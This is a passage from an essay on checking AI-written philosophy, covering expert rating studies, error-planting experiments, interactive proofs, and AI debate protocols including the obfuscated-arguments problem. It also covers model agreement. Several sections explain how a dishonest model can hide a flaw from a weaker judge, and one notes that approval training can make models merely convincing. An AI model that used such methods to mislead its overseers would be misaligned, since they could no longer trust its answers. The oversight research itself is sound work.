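A team led by Yibo Meng of Tsinghua University interviewed 16 philosophy scholars and students every year from 2023 to 2025, and also had them rate philosophical answers without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the interviews the participants at first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally questioned whether it was capable of real philosophical thought.

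According to *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026), the expert readers' later criticism was about understanding, embodiment and responsibility. They hadn't become more pessimistic about AI's performance. As they came to recognize its formal competence, they defined more sharply what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking.

In the blind ratings, though, the participants credited the AI with kinds of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers. This finding comes from the version of the study published in 2026, whereas the abstract of the 2025 preprint lists originality among the AI's significant shortcomings. Both accounts could be right if the complaints came mostly from the interviews and the praise from the ratings. With only 16 participants, a few people could also noticeably change the averages.

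The researchers call the mismatch a failure to adjust expectations, because the participants' beliefs about AI didn't change to match their own ratings. Weinberg suggests the participants might have been defensively changing the standard AI had to meet. He also mentions the researchers' kinder view that the study made the participants think harder about which parts of philosophy are essentially human. He suspects both explanations are partly right.

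The participants may not have been inconsistent. Someone can think an answer is original and still deny that its producer understands it, just as a parrot might say something new without understanding it. But a participant who told the interviewer that AI answers were unoriginal, then rated unlabeled ones as original, would have to give up one of those opinions. The blind rating would be the better guide to the text, since people judge the same words differently when they think they know who wrote them.

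Even a fair rating of originality would not show whether an argument works. McGee's counterexample to modus ponens was highly original, and logicians still disagree about whether it succeeds. The participants also acknowledged that the AI was proficient at formal logic, but a general impression like this can be right about most of an author's arguments and still wrong about a particular one.

David Strohmaier, who works on both AI and philosophy at Cambridge, has been less impressed by the prose. He reviewed a computer science paper that was clearly AI-written and found long chains of semicolons and dashes. The paper made too much of trivial details and put important information in its many appendices. Strohmaier also agrees with skeptics that models tend to dwell on minor technical points, and in October 2026 he knew of no well-documented case of an AI solving a philosophical problem. He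 still expects AI to help solve some, because bad prose doesn't matter much when a model is formalizing theories and testing them against thousands of possible counterexamples.

Bad prose like this may put readers on their guard, but an author can ask the AI for a better style without improving the argument. Readers who rely on bad prose as a warning will then read a weak argument less carefully.

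### Claude's article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published a largely AI-written article by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Goldstein explained in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he worked with Claude much as a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student. Claude did most of the writing, while Goldstein supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the writing and approved the drafts.

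Goldstein, an expert who read Claude's philosophy closely, also found and corrected some errors in it. This is more direct evidence about errors than the ratings provide, but it doesn't show how many he missed. And he had chosen the thesis and helped with the arguments, so he didn't come to the text as a new reader would.

The article's publication shows that those who accepted it thought it deserved to appear. Writing on Daily Nous against AI-written submissions, Schwitzgebel called publication in a leading journal imperfect evidence of high-quality reasoning. The evidence is probably weaker than usual here, because the journal also wanted to start a discussion about AI. An editor can reasonably publish an article for that purpose without being sure that its argument works.

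Even ordinary acceptance by a journal doesn't mean that a paper's argument is sound. Good journals publish papers arguing that free will is compatible with determinism and papers arguing that it isn't. One side's conclusion is false, so referees have approved some unsound arguments. The referees needn't have done anything wrong, because journals ask them whether a paper is a serious contribution, and a paper can be one even if its argument is unsound.

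Later that month, the journal decided to stop accepting AI-authored work, as Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports. In the statement that Linacre quotes, an associate editor says that journals spread new knowledge and also identify and credential talented researchers. An article written mostly by Claude reveals little about Goldstein's talent, even if every line is correct, so this reason for the ban is not a verdict on the article. Goldstein had defended his method by saying that good use of AI leads people to discover more new, important truths. Even if he is right, the journal could still have a good reason for its ban.

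### The AI Philosophy Competition

Philosophers have also begun to test AI's philosophical skills more directly. Weinberg points to a new study, which Daily Nous reported on September 25, 2026, and a writing contest that started around the same time.

Two philosophers, Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, are running the AI Philosophy Competition, which Forethought is funding. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by October 31, 2026, and had to explain how they produced them. The essays had to be, in Daily Nous's words, "primarily AI-generated", though the rules allowed some human guidance.

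The judges include David Chalmers, John Hawthorne, Hilary Greaves, Cian Dorr, and Herman Cappelen and Kenny Easwaran, whose views on intuitions and on proofs came up earlier. The top three prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods. The organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

A panel this experienced should be able to tell whether the best essays are good philosophy. The reports on methods may be even more useful, because they could show how much the human entrants contributed. That contribution might range from typing a single sentence to generating two hundred drafts and spending a week choosing between them.

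The judges already know that AI wrote most of every essay, so the contest won't test whether they can recognize AI text. It also has no entries written entirely by people, so the judges can't make a blind comparison. The prizes go to the essays that impress the judges most, so an essay could win despite a flaw that none of them notices. This is more likely if entrants submitted only their most convincing drafts. If the judges publish their objections to the winning essays, readers will learn more from those than from the ranking.

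### Counting the errors that readers miss

None of these readers worked with texts whose errors the researchers had listed in advance. The raters for *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* came closest, since they judged how well short critiques succeed, but they too relied only on their own judgment. Without an independent list of errors, researchers can count the objections that readers raise but not the ones they miss.

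One way to get such a list is to plant the errors. In a study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to about 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On average, the reviewers reported between 2.6 and 3 of the nine. Some may have noticed others but not mentioned them, especially after finding enough to reject the paper. Even so, reviewers who didn't recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did.

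Philosophers might score differently, because many of the medical errors concerned the design of trials and philosophers get more practice at analyzing arguments. But the experiment would be easy to repeat with them. Researchers could insert an error into a sound argument and ask philosophers to assess it. They could make one step invalid by changing the meaning of a term, swap "every" and "some", or attribute to Kant something he never wrote.

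Researchers would find it harder to plant false premises, because they would have to know that the premises were false. A reader who accepted a planted premise that free will is incompatible with determinism, for example, would be agreeing with many good philosophers. The experiment would therefore work best for invalid steps and factual errors, where experts can agree on the right answer.

Readers would also need to see the correct versions, since someone who judged every paper flawed would catch every planted error. The errors should include some that language models have made by themselves, because errors that people invent for an experiment may be easier to spot than those a model still makes after training on human approval.

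Researchers would need many flawed arguments to measure a low false acceptance rate. A reader who accepts 10% of flawed arguments still has a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1%, the reader would have to catch about 300 in a row.

Researchers can also estimate how many errors readers missed when none were planted. Suppose two philosophers separately check the same long AI-written manuscript. The first finds ten real errors, and the second finds eight, including four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If the second philosopher also found 40% of all the errors, the manuscript contains 8 / 0.4 = 20. Together they found 14, so about six are left.

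Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch. For errors in arguments, the estimate will usually be too low, because both philosophers will tend to find the obvious errors, which makes their lists overlap more, and neither will list an error that looks right to everyone.

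## Questioning, debate and testing the source

After checking a text, a reader can still question its author. This is easier with a language model than with most authors, because the model will keep answering for as long as the reader likes. But its answers are just more text, and they may be as convincing and as wrong as the original argument. Computer scientists have developed methods of questioning that eventually expose a dishonest answerer.

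### Unpredictable questions

Suppose Ben can't tell red from green and is holding two balls that look identical to him. Ann says one is red and the other is green. Ben puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to Ann and asks whether he swapped them. If the colors differ, Ann can always answer correctly. If they are the same, she can only guess, and her chance of getting 20 answers right in a row is less than one in a million.

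This is a simple interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. A strong prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier tests it with questions that the prover can't predict. Ben gets excellent evidence about the colors without seeing them. But the proof isn't transferable, in Easwaran's terms, because a written record of the 20 answers would not convince anyone else. Ann and Ben could have agreed on the coin tosses beforehand.

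*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the idea to a person questioning a language model, and allows for mistakes by both. In its main example, an organizer checks a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker is in two places at once, then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the records. The organizer can reject the claim after one failure, and counts each pass as some evidence for it.

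Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person does correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that they do the check correctly. A false claim then passes a single check with a probability of at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

For the colored balls, *q* is 0.5. If Ben never makes a mistake, he needs five passes in a row to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. If *c* is 0.9, a false claim could pass each check 55% of the time, so he needs six. But each added check also gives Ben another chance to make a mistake that causes a true claim to fail, and he has only a 53% chance of completing six checks without a mistake.

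The schedule is a much harder case. If it has 100 requirements and breaks only one of them, a random check usually misses the problem. With *c* at 0.9, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organizer would need more than 300 passes to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%. Checking all 100 requirements would be quicker. Random questions work best when a false claim fails many of the possible questions, as it does with the balls. This is also true of some calculations. If someone multiplies two large tables of numbers and gets even one entry wrong, at least half of the possible tests of a certain kind will reveal the error.

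### Questioning a model about philosophy

Socrates tested people's claims by questioning them, and a reader can do the same to a language model. But the guarantees for interactive proofs depend on several conditions:

- The claim has to be definitely true or false, and it must stay the same throughout.
- A false claim must have a known chance of failing each check, whatever the model answers.
- The person must do the checks correctly at a known rate, even if the model words its answers in a way that makes this harder.
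- For a true claim to succeed, the model also has to give adequate answers, and the person needs time for enough checks.

Philosophical conversations rarely meet the first condition. People usually respond to a counterexample by revising the claim, as a defender of Cephalus might revise his definition of justice. Zhang and colleagues would treat the revised claim as new and restart the review.

The second condition is even harder to meet. The free-will argument has only three lines, so a reader might as well check them all rather than pick some at random. But if the argument fails because of an objection nobody has thought of, that objection won't be on any list the reader could draw from. As for the third condition, nobody knows how often readers judge philosophical premises correctly. Zhang and colleagues say that their guarantees don't cover contested judgments, and that nobody has tested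 whether people can do the proposed checks reliably, even on suitable tasks.

Questions can still help. A reader can ask what "free" means in line 1, or what would make the premise false, and then think about the answer. In the formal system, these questions don't count as evidence, though they can help the person decide what to check next. The same seems roughly true in philosophy, where the model's answer is one more thing the reader has to inspect. Such questioning extends conceptual inspection, but a reader who accepts the argument just because the model had an answer to everything is relying on trust.

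Random checks are more useful for the factual parts of a paper. If 8 of a paper's 80 references are fake, someone who looks up 20 at random has a 91% chance of finding at least one. The author can't prepare by getting only the most prominent references right.

Readers can also ask a model the same question in separate conversations, so that one answer doesn't influence the other. If the model answers in one conversation that a drunk driver's bad luck makes no moral difference and relies on the opposite in another, at least one answer is wrong. But two consistent answers could both be wrong, since the same training produced them.

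How well questioning works also depends on how much the questioner knows. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to multiple-choice questions. The table shows how often Sonnet kept its first answer throughout and Haiku accepted it.

| Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 67% | 15% |
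| Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test | 25% | 32% |

Haiku's acceptance was good evidence that an answer was right on the science questions, but worthless as evidence on the harder test. These models are out of date, and Haiku wasn't using the random checks or the rule for accepting claims that the theory requires. But a person questioning a model about an unfamiliar part of philosophy may well be in Haiku's position on the harder test, able to ask reasonable questions but unable to tell whether the answers are good.

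### Two models arguing against each other

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having a second AI find the weak points in the first one's answer. The two AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which one wins. In one of their examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person might not have thought of either point, but can easily take both into account.

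The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of a million numbers, too many for the judge to add up.

1. The debater with the wrong total has to say what each half of the list adds up to.
2. If these two figures don't add up to the total, the judge can see the mistake at once. If they do, at least one of them is wrong.
3. The other debater picks a wrong one, and they repeat the process with that half.
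4. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

The judge has settled a dispute about a million numbers by checking a few small sums and one entry. Irving and colleagues also tested the idea with images of handwritten digits. A simple program that saw only six pixels of an image identified the digit 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, its accuracy rose to 89%.

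Philosophical debates can narrow in the same way. A critic of the argument for fatalism can point to the word "must" and ask which meaning the author intends. The judge can then see the problem without trusting anyone. Debate here helps the judge check the argument by understanding it, because it directs attention to where checking is most useful.

A debate about free will is likely to narrow to the premise that we never choose freely if earlier events settled our choices. Although that premise is only one sentence, the judge can't look up whether it is true, as they could with a number in a list. The debate will have helped by showing the judge what the disagreement is about, but the judge still has to decide who is right.

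### When neither side can find the flaw

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more general difficulty, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate.

For example, take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime. To support this, they divide its possible divisors, up to its square root, into a hundred ranges and claim that none contains a divisor. The honest debater knows from the Miller–Rabin test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the divisors. If the honest debater challenges a range at random, the dishonest debater's claim about that range will almost certainly be true.

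The honest debater can win this debate by showing the judge the test. But most subjects have no such test, and there the honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge ignores this objection, a false claim wins, but if the judge accepts it as a refutation, anyone can defeat a long and correct argument by raising the same objection.

Philosophers who are sure that the ontological argument fails, but can't say where, are in the same position. A debate in 1990 between two excellent logicians might not have exposed the contradiction in Gödel's version, because neither would have known about it.

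Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial remedy in 2025. One debater breaks the claim into steps, and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The first debater can then dispute an estimate. The researchers' guarantee holds only if the conclusion doesn't depend on very small differences in the estimates. Even then, the debaters need some way to settle how likely a step is to be true, and the dispute over the premise about free will is entirely about this.

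### Two studies of debate in 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simple form of debate. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that wrote the solution.

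The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which weighted recognizing correct and incorrect solutions equally. The last column shows how often the judge did some checking of its own in a sample of the cases it got right.

| Debaters and judge | Change in score (points) | Judge did its own checking, without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
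| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programming) | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (programming) | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programming) | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions but was still clearly more than chance. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what it had read. With only five pairs, we can't tell which of these differences mattered more.

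Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later exchanges, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict at least 94% of the time. A second model that only defended the solution again did not have the same effect. These results suggest that a reader of philosophy may benefit from asking a separate copy of a good model for just one critique and then checking it.

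Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied human judges too, with 507 people across five experiments. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, people picked the statement they believed, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. In another, one copy of Opus argued for one of the statements and answered questions.

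| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Questioned one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Read a debate, then combined votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

People started below 50% in the main experiment partly because the researchers chose topics on which about half of them would hold a mistaken general belief. Debate clearly helped them, but 58% accuracy is not much better than tossing a coin. People who questioned a single adviser became more confident without becoming more accurate, and the same could happen to anyone who checks an argument by chatting with the model that wrote it.

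The results for AI judges were mixed. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. The paper's title could give the wrong impression, since Sonnet was still right much more often than the people were. The models already knew many of the facts, so a debate could teach them less and lower their accuracy more.

Both studies used questions with known answers, because otherwise the researchers could not have counted the mistakes. In programming, a critic can give an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through it. Counterexamples play a similar role in philosophy, but readers may disagree about whether a counterexample succeeds. By contrast, the people in the study by Carro and colleagues couldn't work out the history of aviation by thinking, so they had to decide which debater to believe. For them, debate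 was mainly a better way of choosing whom to trust.

Debate is therefore likely to help most with ambiguities, invalid steps and missing objections, which readers can assess once someone has pointed them out. The raters in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* often agreed about how strong an objection was, which is encouraging. When a premise depends on a disputed intuition, debate could just give the more persuasive side another chance to win readers over.

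### Trusting what works on checkable questions

Another approach is to test the source of the argument instead of the argument. In the Forethought essay, Bentham's Bulldog describes a proposal by Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of advanced AI:

1. Build several very capable AI systems that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, for example, and another to simple general principles.
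2. Test them all on questions with answers that people can check, in subjects such as mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
3. Ask the most successful ones about philosophy, and trust their answers.

This openly replaces conceptual inspection with trust. The trust is sensible, because people rely on a good record all the time. Shulman's tests are meant to estimate something like *p*, the probability that an argument from a given source is sound, in the formula for the source's effect.

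The main objection is that skill may not transfer. Bentham's Bulldog, who also raises it, suggests that reasoning well about checkable questions might mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while reasoning well about morality might require starting with the right intuitions. A system that starts with bad intuitions could reason its way to a consistent set of false beliefs.

Suppose two systems get the same scores in mathematics, physics and forecasting, but disagree about whether a choice can be free if earlier events settled it. No result in those subjects favors either view. Newcomb's problem is easier to test, because someone could set up the boxes and see who does best. If the predictor is reliable, the people who take one box will go home with more money. But defenders of taking both boxes already accept this. They say that the predictor rewards irrational people, and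 no further experiment would show whether they are right.

Bentham's Bulldog has two replies. The first is that humans seem to know some philosophical truths even though evolution selected them only for survival and reproduction, so general intelligence may bring philosophical ability with it. The second is that a superintelligent system might not have some of the biases that cause bad human intuitions, such as the failure to care more about a problem that affects a million people than one that affects a thousand. These replies make it plausible that ability in checkable subjects is some evidence of philosophical ability. But plenty of people who are excellent at mathematics or programming are poor philosophers, and Isaac Newton's success in physics didn't make his alchemy reliable.

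Training on approval is another reason to doubt that a good record in mathematics carries over to philosophy, because a model could learn to be careful in the first and merely convincing in the second. A bad record seems more informative, because a model that confuses "every" and "some" in its mathematics will probably do so in its philosophy too.

Tests closer to philosophy would help. Researchers could use arguments with planted errors, or train a model only on texts from before 1963 and see whether it comes up with Gettier's objection. If it did, that would show that the model can find an objection leading philosophers missed, but not that it can judge a premise they still disagree about.

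### The ladder

In Bentham's Bulldog's other plan, philosophers grade AI systems, and the best of these systems grade the next generation. This doesn't require skill to transfer from another subject, because the graders judge philosophy from the start. Grading the first generation extends conceptual inspection, since a philosopher reads and assesses the AI's reasoning. In later generations, the reasoning may be too difficult for any human to follow, and people would have to trust the grades.

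That trust depends on every generation in the chain. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of grading well enough for the next to be an improvement. After ten generations, the chance that all of them succeeded is about 60%. Nobody at the start of the chain could tell whether any generation had failed, or which one. Each generation could also inherit its graders' blind spots.

People could reduce this risk by planting errors at every level, because putting a flaw into an argument is usually easier than finding one. A generation of graders that stopped noticing the errors an earlier one had planted would be a clear sign of trouble. But the test would cover only the kinds of error that the earlier generation could recognize.

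Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. A commenter on the essay predicted that a superintelligent AI will say there are no objective moral truths, and that philosophers like Bentham's Bulldog will refuse to believe it. Anyone who relies on the ladder needs to decide in advance what they would do in that case. If they would accept only answers they already found plausible, they would not be trusting the ladder.

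### Agreement among models

Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for questions on which different AI systems reach the same answer, since systems that track the truth should converge on it. Readers can already try this by giving an argument to several models and counting how many accept it. Relying on the count means trusting the models' judgment, and how useful the count is depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

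Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 88% of the time (odds of 0.6⁵ to 0.4⁵). If they always give the same answer because they learned it from the same texts, a unanimous answer is still right only 60% of the time. If they share an answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest, the figure is only about 62%, because most of the unanimous answers are shared ones.

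The forum post *llms views on philosophy 2026* (2026) reports several models' answers to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which each model took five times. Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2 took one box in Newcomb's problem every time, though slightly more philosophers prefer two. No model ever refused to flip the switch in the trolley case or agreed to push the man. All accepted that there is a priori knowledge, but they tended to think there is little philosophical knowledge.

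The models may agree about Newcomb's problem because taking one box is correct. They may also have learned the answer from online discussions where it is popular, or from each other's output. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. It was also informal, and the models it tested are no longer the best.

Models also appear to underestimate how much philosophers disagree. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected the profiles and survey answers of 277 philosophers. They gave seven models each philosopher's profile, including areas of specialization and where the philosopher got a PhD, and asked the models to answer the survey as that person would. On a typical question, the real philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times as much variance (a measure of spread) as the models' answers. On ten of the 100 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave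 the same answer for every philosopher it answered for.

The models also relied on stereotypes. In the PhilPapers Survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favor an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' imitations, the average difference was 69 points.

This is only indirect evidence about agreement among models. Shi and Haupt asked the models to imitate other people rather than give their own views, and didn't measure how often different models agreed. They also used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer, which may have removed some variety. And the real philosophers had left about four fifths of the questions blank. But the result applies directly when a reader asks a model to play ten philosophers and have them review an argument. The panel will probably agree much more than ten real philosophers would.

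Letting models discuss a question can make their agreement even less informative. Carro and colleagues used copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as judges in panels of three, and instructed some to start with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one. When the panel didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When it had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

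In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer about twice as often as a wrong one. In panels that mixed models from different companies, they gave up wrong answers more often, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, which may explain part of the difference.

A commenter on the forum post described passing messages between GPT-5, which defended the existence of objective moral truths, and Claude Opus 4.1, which argued against it, until Claude conceded. Claude's agreement was hardly independent support for GPT-5's view.

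Readers who want to use agreement as evidence should therefore ask models from different companies, in separate conversations, before any of them has seen another's answer. Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Three models are unlikely to invent the same fake reference by chance, which helps explain why references that several models give are usually real. But a question like whether an argument is sound has only two possible answers, so models can easily agree by chance.

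The reasons models give for accepting or rejecting an argument are more useful than the number that accept it. If four models accept an argument and a fifth objects that "free" changes meaning between lines 1 and 3, the reader can check the objection against those lines.
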